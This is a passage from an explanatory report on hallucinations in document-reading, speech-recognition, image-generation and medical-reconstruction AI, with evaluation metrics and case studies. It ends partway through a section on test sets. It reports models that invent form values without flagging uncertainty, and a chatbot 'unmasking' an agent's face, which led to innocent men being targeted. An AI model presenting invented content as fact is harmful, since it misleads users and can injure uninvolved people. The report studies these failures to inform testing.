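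Most of the improvement seems to have come from the worked examples, since the model had already reached 52.2 before reinforcement learning. Its starting score is uncertain because the published results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Newer models still guess when they cannot interpret a field. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested current models on handwritten maternity records from South Africa. The 49 real forms were full of abbreviations and notes squeezed outside the boxes. The latest Google and OpenAI models reached about 85% accuracy on fields with a fixed set of answers. GPT-5.4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6%. When a model could not interpret a field, it left the field blank, chose the nearest plausible value or made something up, and it never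 flagged its uncertainty.

A model can also invent a value for a field that is blank on the page. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the characteristic failure on crowded forms. These forms contain many dates, amounts and reference numbers in the same format, so the model can easily put a value from one box into another.

### Skipped lines, loops and misplaced table cells

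Traditional software finds the lines on a page, then processes them one by one. A model that writes out the page has to use the image and its own output so far to determine where to continue. If two lines look alike, it can lose its place and skip or repeat a passage.

In the Uruguayan archive study, Gardella and colleagues found transcripts that left out the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others started well and then repeated the same few tokens, often after a long row of dots. Karamolegkou and colleagues saw this kind of loop in multimodal models, where it affected at most about 1.5% of outputs, but not in the two traditional systems they tested.

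Long documents make omissions worse. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Commercial models often stopped before the end of a long list. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own extraction product ranked first, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Bias is a harder explanation to support for the drop in Gemini's score, because it compares a competitor's model only with itself, although the choice of documents could still have affected it.

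Tables can go wrong even when every number is correct. Suppose a financial report has a "Revenue" heading over two columns, 2024 and 2025, and the model returns the 2024 figure as the revenue for 2025. Both figures are on the page, so a search for the number will find it. Zhang and colleagues link several such failures to particular layouts:

- A merged heading can lead the model to attach a value to the wrong column.
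- A table that runs over a page break can lose its second part.
- A cell that contains several fields can come back as one undivided string.

### What a low character error rate can hide

The standard score for transcription is the character error rate (CER). It compares the output with a correct transcription and counts the edits needed to make them match:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number of extra ones, and N the number of characters in the correct text. Every character counts equally.

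If a system misreads only one character on a 2,000-character invoice page, turning a total of £1,386.00 into £1,886.00, its character error rate (CER) is 0.05%, and the customer overpays by £500. Another system might garble 40 characters in the delivery terms but read the total correctly. Its CER is 2%, forty times as high, but the customer pays the right amount.

Field-level accuracy is the share of required fields whose values match the page. Suppose the clerk needs eight fields from this invoice, including the total but not the delivery terms.

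| Error on the page | CER | Fields correct | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit in the total | 0.05% | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | £500 too much |
| 40 wrong characters in the delivery terms | 2% | 8 of 8 (100%) | Correct |

The Uruguayan study shows the same blind spot on real documents. Gardella and colleagues compared four traditional systems with 13 multimodal ones on typewritten pages scanned from microfilm. They ran every system locally because the archive is sensitive, so the study does not cover commercial models such as GPT or Gemini. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract. But its mean was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, because it did very badly on some pages. The advantage of multimodal models therefore depends partly on which average a buyer looks at.

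The researchers then checked the outputs against the page images for hallucinations and found extra names in lists of people, even where the print was clear. Adding one 12-character name to a page of 2,000 characters raises the CER by only 0.6 percentage points. But in an archive used to investigate a dictatorship, that name could place someone in a record where they never appeared. Gardella and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so their study can't show which system invents the least.

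Field-level accuracy would reflect an extra name if the test treated the list as a field, but an overall average can hide errors in an important field. If 50 of 1,000 invoices have a wrong total and the other seven fields are always right, overall field accuracy is 99.4%, yet one payment in twenty is wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for the accuracy of the total on its own. Arithmetic checks, such as whether net plus tax equals the total, will catch some of these errors.

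Blank fields can inflate the score too. On a form with 10 completed fields and 90 empty ones, a system that returns nothing gets 90% if the scorer gives credit for correct blanks. *ExtractBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the LlamaIndex benchmark of the same name, deals with this by counting omissions separately from values invented for empty fields. The invoice with £1,886.00 fits neither count, so wrong values in completed fields need a separate count.

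## Why transcripts contain words nobody said

The correct transcript of a silent stretch of a recording is blank, but Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes a sentence there. Most research on invented speech concerns Whisper, which is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

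### How a speech model writes text

Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows, using an encoder and a decoder like those in models that describe photographs. The language prior therefore affects every word, which usually helps. For example, "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, and the prior makes Whisper more likely to choose the one that fits the rest of the sentence. When there is no speech, the prior can produce a whole sentence that nobody said.

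CTC models, another type of recogniser, assign each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a blank. Silence should come out as a row of blanks, which the software then deletes. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared a CTC model with Whisper-large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52%, so the CTC design reduces the problem but does not remove it.

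Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work for the speech company Smallest AI, disrupted the encoders of a CTC model and a transducer, a related design that also uses blanks. When they bypassed the last encoder block, the output became garbled or repetitive. None of the 354 outputs they judged was fluent but made up. In these designs, at least, losing the acoustic information was not enough to make the models produce a believable sentence.

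### Subtitles, stopping and loops

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with loosely matched text. A video might end with music while its subtitle file shows a translator's credit, and a model trained on that pair learns to transcribe music as credits. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because OpenAI has not released the training data, but the invented phrases fit it well. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that "thanks for watching" made up 10% of Whisper's output on recordings without speech. Another common phrase credited the subtitles to Amara, a subtitling community.

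The decoder also has trouble leaving a silent clip blank, because it has to end the transcript before writing any words, and most of its training consisted of writing fluent text. As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and by default the software can discard the text when this probability is above 0.6. But Zolkepli points out that some software for running Whisper on servers, such as vLLM, leaves out this check.

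The information needed to reject a silent clip reaches the decoder. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell speech from non-speech using the model's internal activations after the first decoder block. The later blocks still often produce text.

A third problem is looping, which can happen because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a repeated phrase can make another repetition more likely. Zolkepli tested this with 1,440 clips in which a sound unit was repeated a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, Whisper's faster "turbo" version wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained. Large-v3 had no such excess at the 95th percentile.

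### Inventions in recorded interviews

The best-known study of Whisper, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them all through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in April and May 2023.

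The researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person said. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. Of the 26,280 individual transcripts, 312 contained invented text, or about 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts.

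Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Some described violence that nobody had mentioned, while others contained invented names, family relationships or illnesses. A third group sounded like a broadcaster or directed the reader to a website.

Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The researchers suggest that pauses explain the gap, since an average of 41% of each aphasia segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. The evidence for this is modest. Within the aphasia group, segments with inventions were 42.4% non-vocal, compared with 40.6% for those without. The published regression implies that an increase in non-vocal time from 15% to 41% raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, which would account for only part of the difference between the groups.

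OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when its transcripts of only 12 of the 187 segments still contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran these segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the 187 segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show whether the other systems fail on different segments.

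### Recordings without any speech

Barański and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, everyday sounds and silence, after removing files whose tags suggested voices or music. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, and 9% contained repeated loops of text.

Clip length strongly affected how often Whisper hallucinated text. In a smaller test, the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the type of sound alone does not determine what Whisper hallucinates.

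In a further experiment, the team took 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. When each added sound lasted ten seconds, 12% of the transcripts contained loops or known stock phrases, and at thirty seconds 45% did. Most of these errors were loops. A doctor who examines a patient in silence for half a minute creates similar conditions, though this test used public voice recordings.

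Zolkepli, of the Malaysian company Scicom, published a newer test in September 2026. It used 1,810 clips without speech, including 42 of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The table shows the percentage of clips for which each model wrote at least one word. The last row is for a version that the company Mesolitica adapted to Malay, using training data that included audio without speech.

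| Model | Room tone (42 clips) | Music (600) | Other sounds (1,168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 61.9 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 59.5 | 96.7 | 80.7 |
| Malaysian Whisper turbo v3 | 16.7 | 31.0 | 9.3 |

Large-v3 wrote words for about 92% of all 1,810 clips, more than twice the rate that Barański and colleagues found. The two tests used different model settings and different sounds, and Zolkepli's included music. The rate for ordinary speech is far lower than either figure.

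Testing on audio trimmed to the speech can miss this problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where Whisper had repeated itself or written words during silence. The rate was 54.7% in AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, and 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but trims the audio to the speech. Someone choosing a system for meetings or consultations should therefore test it on recordings that still contain the pauses.

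### Why word error rate cannot score a silent clip

Word error rate (WER), the usual score for a transcript, has the same formula as the character error rate, (S + D + I) / N, but counts words instead of characters, so N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a patient says "I stopped the tablets on Monday" and the transcript has "Sunday", one of six words is wrong and the WER is 17%.

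When nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty and N is zero. If the system writes "thank you for watching", the formula gives four divided by zero, which is undefined. A tester can avoid this by dividing the total errors across all clips by the total number of spoken words. But in a test with 10,000 spoken words, those four invented words would raise the WER by only 0.04 percentage points.

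For silent clips, researchers therefore use a hallucination rate, which is the share of clips for which the model produces text. The rate depends on what counts as text. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of the room-tone clips, but it produced at least a full stop for all of them.

WER is also a poor guide to inventions when people are speaking. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had ten paid annotators listen to 3,611 short excerpts from company earnings calls, read the transcripts from seven recognisers, and mark any words that matched nothing in the sound. Two people worked on each excerpt, and a third settled disagreements. Some transcripts with inventions had a WER of only about 6%, and WER overlapped heavily between transcripts with and without inventions.

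### Attempts to repair Whisper

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in the decoder's self-attention heads, which determine how much each word already written influences the next one. Every layer of Whisper-large-v3's decoder has 20 heads, numbered 0 to 19. The researchers switched off the heads with one number in every layer, repeated this for each number, then tried combinations. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 cut the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.10%, but it raised the WER on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, from 2.12% to 3.57%.

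They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.51% of the clips, a cut of 84%, and its WER was almost unchanged at 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way removed nearly all the invented text but raised the WER to 100%, which made the model useless for transcription.

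The claim that three of 20 heads cause most of the problem needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues retrained the heads with those three numbers in each of the decoder's 32 layers, which is 96 heads out of 640. Heads with the same number in different layers may do different jobs. They also chose the heads using the same clips on which they tested the final model.

The retraining itself seems to work. *AURA* (2026) reports a reproduction that reached about 2% and a method that did nearly as well without first identifying particular heads.

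*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* presents a repair that needs no retraining. It has three steps:

1. Record the decoder's activations on clips without speech, some of which led Whisper to write text while others correctly stayed blank.
2. Subtract the activations for the blank clips from the others and find the few directions in which the two groups differ most.
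3. During transcription, remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions.

The new activation is h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B, where h is the original activation, the rows of B are the directions, and α is the strength of the change. With α at 1, the change removes everything along those directions. The change raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, so its built-in safeguard rejects more clips. The gated version makes the change only when a first pass puts that probability at 5% or more, which leaves most clear speech unaffected.

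The table compares these repairs on Whisper-large-v3. The middle column is the percentage of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced text, and the last is the WER on LibriSpeech's clean recordings.

| Repair | Clips with text, before and after | WER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads retrained (original) | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Three heads retrained (reproduction) | 98.00 → 2.13 | 1.91 → 2.10 |
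| Activation editing without chosen heads | 98.00 → 4.47 | 1.91 → 2.05 |
| Projection, gated | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |
| Projection, always on | 76.08 → 0.87 | 4.06 → 12.95 |

The starting rates differ even though the model and clips are the same. The projection tests counted only text that got past Whisper's own safeguard. *AURA* reports 98% for raw output and 89% after normalising the text. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable.

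Projection also discards some real speech. The gated version rejected 2.9% of the clean LibriSpeech recordings as silence, and the always-on version rejected 10.5%. Putting a separate speech detector in front of an unmodified Whisper may be the better choice. This setup's hallucination rate averaged 5.2% over three sets of sounds, compared with 4.1% for gated projection, but it rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings.

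Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder's activations instead. This cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate from 87% to 27% on their set of non-speech audio, but slightly reduced its accuracy on speech.

A repaired model with a low WER on audiobooks may still miss a patient's quiet "yes". The Malay version in Zolkepli's test was the best at leaving silent clips blank, but it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

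Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both noise with an empty transcript and synthetic speech that contains the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%.

### How newer speech systems compare

Newer systems still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,000 difficult clips of machine hum, wind and similar noise, some with very faint speech underneath. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. The researchers, who work for Alibaba, trained their own model partly on pure noise, and it wrote text for 4.5%. They did not run Whisper on these clips, so the results do not show how much better the newer systems are.

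All seven recognisers in the earnings-call study invented words, including two versions of Nvidia's Canary and its Parakeet model, a transducer, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models. A modified Whisper had the lowest rate, 21.4%. Whisper-large-v3 reached 23.8% and Parakeet 33.7%, while the older Whisper-large-v2 had the highest rate, 43.8%. Users should expect much lower rates in ordinary speech, because Barański and colleagues chose excerpts on which the recognisers disagreed most.

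Many of the inventions were short fillers such as "okay" or "thank you", but the researchers' judge model, GPT-4o mini, rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe. Software for detecting inventions did poorly. The best detector for large-v3 missed about four in ten of the affected transcripts, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms.

Some newer models may inherit the fault from Whisper. Developers often use Whisper to transcribe large amounts of audio, filter out the obvious inventions and train another model on the rest. Zolkepli argues that the new model's training data then contains no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript. This is plausible, but the study does not test it by training one model with the filter and another without.

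In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* gives the company's figure as 89%. This reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a 90% cut could leave a rate of 6% or 0.1%. OpenAI's *migrating from whisper to gpt transcribe* explains how to replace Whisper with gpt-transcribe, another newer model, which the December test did not cover.

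### From transcript to clinical note

An AI scribe often works in two stages. A speech recogniser turns the consultation into a transcript, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. Either stage can introduce an error, as these made-up examples show.

| In the consultation | Transcript | Note | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence while the doctor examines a knee | "Take ibuprofen three times a day." | Ibuprofen three times daily | Speech recogniser |
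| "I'm not taking warfarin." | "I'm taking warfarin." | Takes warfarin | Speech recogniser |
| "We could do a blood test if it hasn't settled." | Correct | Blood test ordered | Language model |

In the first two cases, the note agrees with the transcript, so only someone who replays the recording will find the error. In the third, comparing the note with the transcript is enough to find it. The second stage can remove some invented phrases, since a model writing a clinical note would probably leave out "thanks for watching". But it can also make an error harder to notice by turning an odd sentence in the transcript into normal medical wording.

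*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in the second stage and is the source of the rates for clinical notes given earlier, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. Clinicians used a fixed classification of errors to label sentences from notes that language models had written under 18 different set-ups. A separate part of the framework assessed how much harm each error could do.

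At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a note of 20 sentences would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors fell independently. The rate is an average over the 18 set-ups, some better than others, so it does not describe any one product. The study evaluated the summarising of text, so the rate does not include words that a speech recogniser had already wrongly added to the transcript.

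All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe, and the study tested the company's own system for generating documents. The figures may still be right, but people without a stake in the product need to confirm them. Such independent checks are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 papers on medical summarisation. Only two of those papers tested a system on data from outside institutions, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

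The same checklist gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates, with the Tortus figure the lowest. Differences in the task and in the definition of a hallucination could explain much of that spread. A buyer given a rate by a vendor should ask whether the evaluators compared the notes with the transcript or with the recording, since only a comparison with the recording covers both stages.

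## When the output is itself an image or a recording

When a model produces images or audio, what counts as a hallucination depends on the task. A product image generated from an instruction contains a hallucination if it contradicts the instruction or adds something a buyer would take as fact, such as a safety badge. An enlarged photograph, a reconstructed scan or a cleaned-up recording should preserve its source, so any detail the source does not support is a hallucination, however realistic it seems.

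A generated image always contains details the prompt didn't specify. If the prompt asks for a kettle on a table, for example, the table must have some colour. Testers therefore have to decide which additions matter. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) treats hallucination in generated images as a separate question from how well the image matches the prompt.

### Scoring a generated image with questions

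A common way to score such images is to split the instruction into small questions, have a multimodal model answer them from the picture, and count the answers that don't match the instruction. Suppose a shop asks for "a white kettle with a black handle, to the left of two blue mugs, with a label that reads 1.7 L". The generator returns a picture with three mugs and an energy-rating badge on the kettle.

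| Question | Required answer | Answer from the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a kettle? | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| What colour is the kettle? | White | White | Pass |
| What colour is its handle? | Black | Black | Pass |
| How many mugs are there? | Two | Three | Fail |
| What colour are the mugs? | Blue | Blue | Pass |
| Is the kettle to the left of the mugs? | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| What does the label read? | 1.7 L | 1.7 L | Pass |

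The picture scores six out of seven, or 86%. The badge does not lower the score, although a false energy rating could mislead customers and an extra mug probably wouldn't. Questions drawn only from the instruction cannot catch additions like the badge, so the list also needs an open question, such as "What other text, logos or symbols are visible?"

The checking model can also be wrong. If it gets each of the seven questions wrong 5% of the time, independently, a perfect picture has only a 70% chance of passing them all. Its mistakes can hide faults too. The open models in the HalluScope test often reported plausible objects that were absent, and a checker that does the same might report forks on a dinner table where the generator left them out. Asking "How many mugs are there?" without showing the checker the instruction at least avoids suggesting the answer. People should compare a sample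 of the checker's answers with their own before relying on the scores.

Scores also depend on how hard the prompts are. The prompts in *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) use common objects and constraints that anyone can check by eye, but a language model wrote them with instructions to expose failures in three versions of one image generator, Infinity. A failure rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

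### Speech that skips, repeats or adds words

A text-to-speech model can skip, repeat or add words while sounding natural. If it drops the "not" from "Do not take these with alcohol", the listener hears the opposite advice and has no reason to doubt it.

The standard check for synthetic speech uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the audio and a program to compare the transcript with the original text using the word error rate. This finds many missing and repeated words with little effort, but the score includes the recogniser's own mistakes.

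Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, measured those mistakes by running the same recognisers on human readings of the test sentences. On 500 audiobook sentences, OWSM, the recogniser they were evaluating, missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. Very rare words occur less than about once in three million words and include many surnames and place names.

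The researchers then added two more recognisers and counted a synthetic word as wrong only if at least one of the three detected it in the human recording and none detected it in any synthetic version. For very rare words, this cut the apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for one speech generator, F5-TTS, and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another, Kokoro. Some of the remaining errors were only spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy".

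Those rates are low partly because F5-TTS had eight attempts at each sentence and Kokoro four, and only one attempt had to be good. With a single attempt, F5-TTS's error rate over all words was 0.63% instead of 0.22%, and this figure is more relevant to someone who generates a message once and sends it. Borodin and colleagues also ignored inserted words, including repetitions, and had not yet run a listening test.

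A recogniser can also miss a real error. If the voice garbles a word, the recogniser's language prior may lead it to transcribe the intended word, so the transcript matches the text. Requiring agreement between recognisers would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms. For names, doses and telephone numbers, somebody should listen to the recording.

Checking synthetic speech by transcribing it is even less reliable in languages with poor speech tools. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reported a word error rate after synthesis and transcription of 7% in English and 34% in Kazakh. Some of the Kazakh errors came from the synthetic voice, which pronounced the city of Oskemen as "Askemin", but the overall rate does not show how many of the others came from the recogniser. A pass mark set on English speech would therefore be meaningless for Kazakh.

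### Why missing detail has to come from training data

Suppose a phone app shrinks a photograph by averaging each four-by-four block of pixels into one. A pixel with a brightness of 100 could come from sixteen pixels of 100, or from eight of 50 and eight of 150. The first block could be smooth skin and the second the edge of a scar, but they look the same in the small photograph.

The general form of the problem is y = Ax, where x is the original image, A is the recording process and y is the data that survive. Let n be any pattern that the recording process reduces to zero, so that An = 0. Then:

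A(x + n) = Ax + An = y

The images x and x + n fit the recorded data equally well. In the example, n is the pattern that subtracts 50 from eight pixels and adds 50 to the other eight.

Many detailed images can shrink to the same small image. A model that enlarges the small image produces one of them, and which one depends on its training data. If most of the faces in that data had smooth skin, the model will tend to produce smooth skin. Shrinking the result and comparing it with the source won't expose the invented detail, because the true image and the invented one shrink to the same pixels.

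Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has the same problem. The scanner measures how strongly patterns of coarse and fine detail are present, and software builds the image from those measurements. Skipping some measurements shortens the scan, but several plausible images can then fit the rest. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, explains that training can lead a reconstruction model to favour an image with invented or missing details, and that the risk rises as the scanner collects less data.

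### An "enhanced" photograph of a suspect

In September 2025, after the fatal shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person it wanted to identify. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah then posted an AI-altered version on Facebook and called it "much clearer" than the images in the media.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the altered picture with the FBI's photograph. The altered picture had an unnaturally smooth face, a meaningless symbol on the cap, and a watch and a bystander in black trousers that were not in the original. Facebook users shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The sheriff's office later added a warning that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but refused to delete it.

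After police arrested a suspect, people compared his mugshot with the altered picture, saw that the ears and mouth did not match, and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man. DW traced these differences to the artificial image. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures hamper an investigation because the public starts looking for somebody else.

The watch and the bystander were easy to spot because the FBI's photograph was available for comparison. The altered face was harder to check, since the original showed the person in a cap and sunglasses.

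### Lost and invented structures in medical scans

Errors in medical images can be much less obvious than a stray watch. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows one reconstruction with an extra fold in the brain and another that erased the signs of torn knee cartilage.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a way to search for such errors. The researchers work for the US Food and Drug Administration, though the paper does not represent its policy. Their method needs a reference image from a full scan:

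1. Cut the reconstruction and the reference into the same small patches.
2. Measure how well each pair of patches matches at every level of detail, from broad shapes to fine edges.
3. Flag the patch if the match falls below a set level before reaching the required fineness.

They applied it to four brain images from children, divided into 196 patches. The table also gives structural similarity (SSIM), a common quality score for the whole image, where 1 means identical.

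| Reconstruction | Data used | Patches flagged | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calculation | Nearly all | 2 (1%) | 0.96 |
| Standard calculation | Half | 22 (11%) | 0.95 |
| Standard calculation | A third | 60 (31%) | 0.92 |
| Neural network (U-Net) | A third | 43 (22%) | 0.93 |
| Older method with hand-written rules (PLS-TV) | A third | 42 (21%) | 0.93 |

The neural network did better than the standard calculation on the same data, but much worse than a full scan. Its SSIM was only 0.03 lower than the full scan's, so someone who saw only that score would not know that more than a fifth of the patches had been flagged. The older method did about as badly, so the problem comes as much from the missing data as from AI.

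A flag does not prove a hallucination. The researchers reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found anomalies in the great majority, including thickened grey matter and a missing dark spot. They also found errors that the method had missed. The 22% is not an estimate for hospital scanners, because the test used only four images and a network trained on adults.

In a second experiment, Kc and colleagues used AI to enlarge computed tomography (CT) images fourfold. On 188 images from one patient, the method flagged 787 of 12,032 patches (6.5%) when the images were sharper than those in the training set, and 451 (3.7%) when they were similar. One enlarged image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. Another showed air in fatty tissue, which a radiologist might read as a sign of serious illness.

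A newer network scored better on the usual quality measures but had more flagged patches, 901 and 502. The researchers say some of the increase may be false alarms. Still, a buyer who chose between the two networks on those measures alone could end up with the one that hallucinates more.

The usual scores miss these errors because they average over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated the effect of software erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a pea. Under their assumptions, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, another common score, would change by only about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in the average squared error.

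A review of 263 studies recorded only 18 that used both a quality score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. This information came mainly from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number may be higher.

*VHA* (2026) describes another way to score an enlarged image, using questions generated from both the original and the enlargement. Questions about the original show what the enlargement lost, and questions about the enlargement show what it added. Like the patch method, this works only in tests where the original exists.

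AI reconstruction may still be worth using in hospitals. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* tested how well three readers found tumours that had spread to the brain. With the AI-enlarged scans, their average detection score rose from 0.797 to 0.842, and all three reported fewer false tumours. However, the comparison was with another AI reconstruction, not a conventional one, and the share of real tumours found did not clearly change. A reader study like this is still much better evidence than a quality score, because it tests the decision the scan has to support.

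### Cleaned-up speech

Some noise-removal tools generate a new recording instead of filtering the old one, so they can change what the speaker said. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucinations, which alter the words, from acoustic ones, which alter features such as the speaker's voice.

*ArtiFree* (2025) reports that one family of generative tools for cleaning up speech inserts or substitutes speech sounds mainly in heavy noise, where people most want help, and that the result can still get high quality scores. Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026), in *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, found that the model's probabilities for the sounds it generated helped identify errors that ordinary quality filters had missed. Such a filter is useful for discarding bad clips from a large collection, but it cannot recover a word that the noise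 covered. Anyone who transcribes cleaned-up speech should keep the original recording and check disputed words against it.

### Uses that are unsafe whatever the score

Nobody should identify a person from an AI-enhanced face. If two people's faces produce the same blurred pixels, the software cannot tell them apart and will give both the same enhanced face. Some tools add randomness and return a different face each time, but the randomness is unrelated to who was in front of the camera. A high average score on test photographs doesn't change this, because the detail that would distinguish the two people is missing from the source.

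A covered face is the extreme case. In January 2026, X users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" an immigration agent who had shot a woman in Minneapolis. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the resulting face circulated with the name Steve Grove, and at least two men of that name, unconnected with the shooting, became targets of public anger. Hany Farid, an image analysis specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced face can look clear and still be worthless for identification.

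For the same reason, an enlarged photograph cannot be used to read an illegible number plate or invoice total, nor generated speech to identify a speaker or settle a disputed word. The same applies to objects in a person's hand. PolitiFact examined an AI image of another Minneapolis shooting that showed something like a handgun where video showed a phone. It suggested that the image may have come from a request to "enhance" a video frame.

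Some police forces have changed how they use AI-altered images. In September 2026, a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered picture of suspects and said his office would use only unaltered images, as Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Police in Leesburg, Virginia, used ChatGPT only to show a robbery suspect's sweatshirt more clearly, cropped out the face and kept the picture out of the evidence, according to FOX 5 DC's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect*. This use is easier to defend because they already knew about the sweatshirt and the number on it from the original footage and witnesses.

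## Building the test set and setting the pass mark

A buyer needs to know how often a system will fail on the buyer's own documents or recordings, and how serious the failures will be. The buyer can estimate both with a test set, which is a collection of inputs with known correct answers. The buyer also needs a pass mark, which is the result a system must reach before anyone uses it. Teams that test text systems have worked out how to build test sets and set pass marks, and most of their practices carry over to images, documents and sound, with some additions.

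### Practices carried over from text

Several public bodies have published guides to testing text systems. One of the latest, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2026. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide from the Singapore government agency IMDA, puts hallucination and inaccuracy first among five risks to test.

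The left column below lists what careful teams do for text. The right column lists the extra steps needed for other media because of the failures described in earlier sections.

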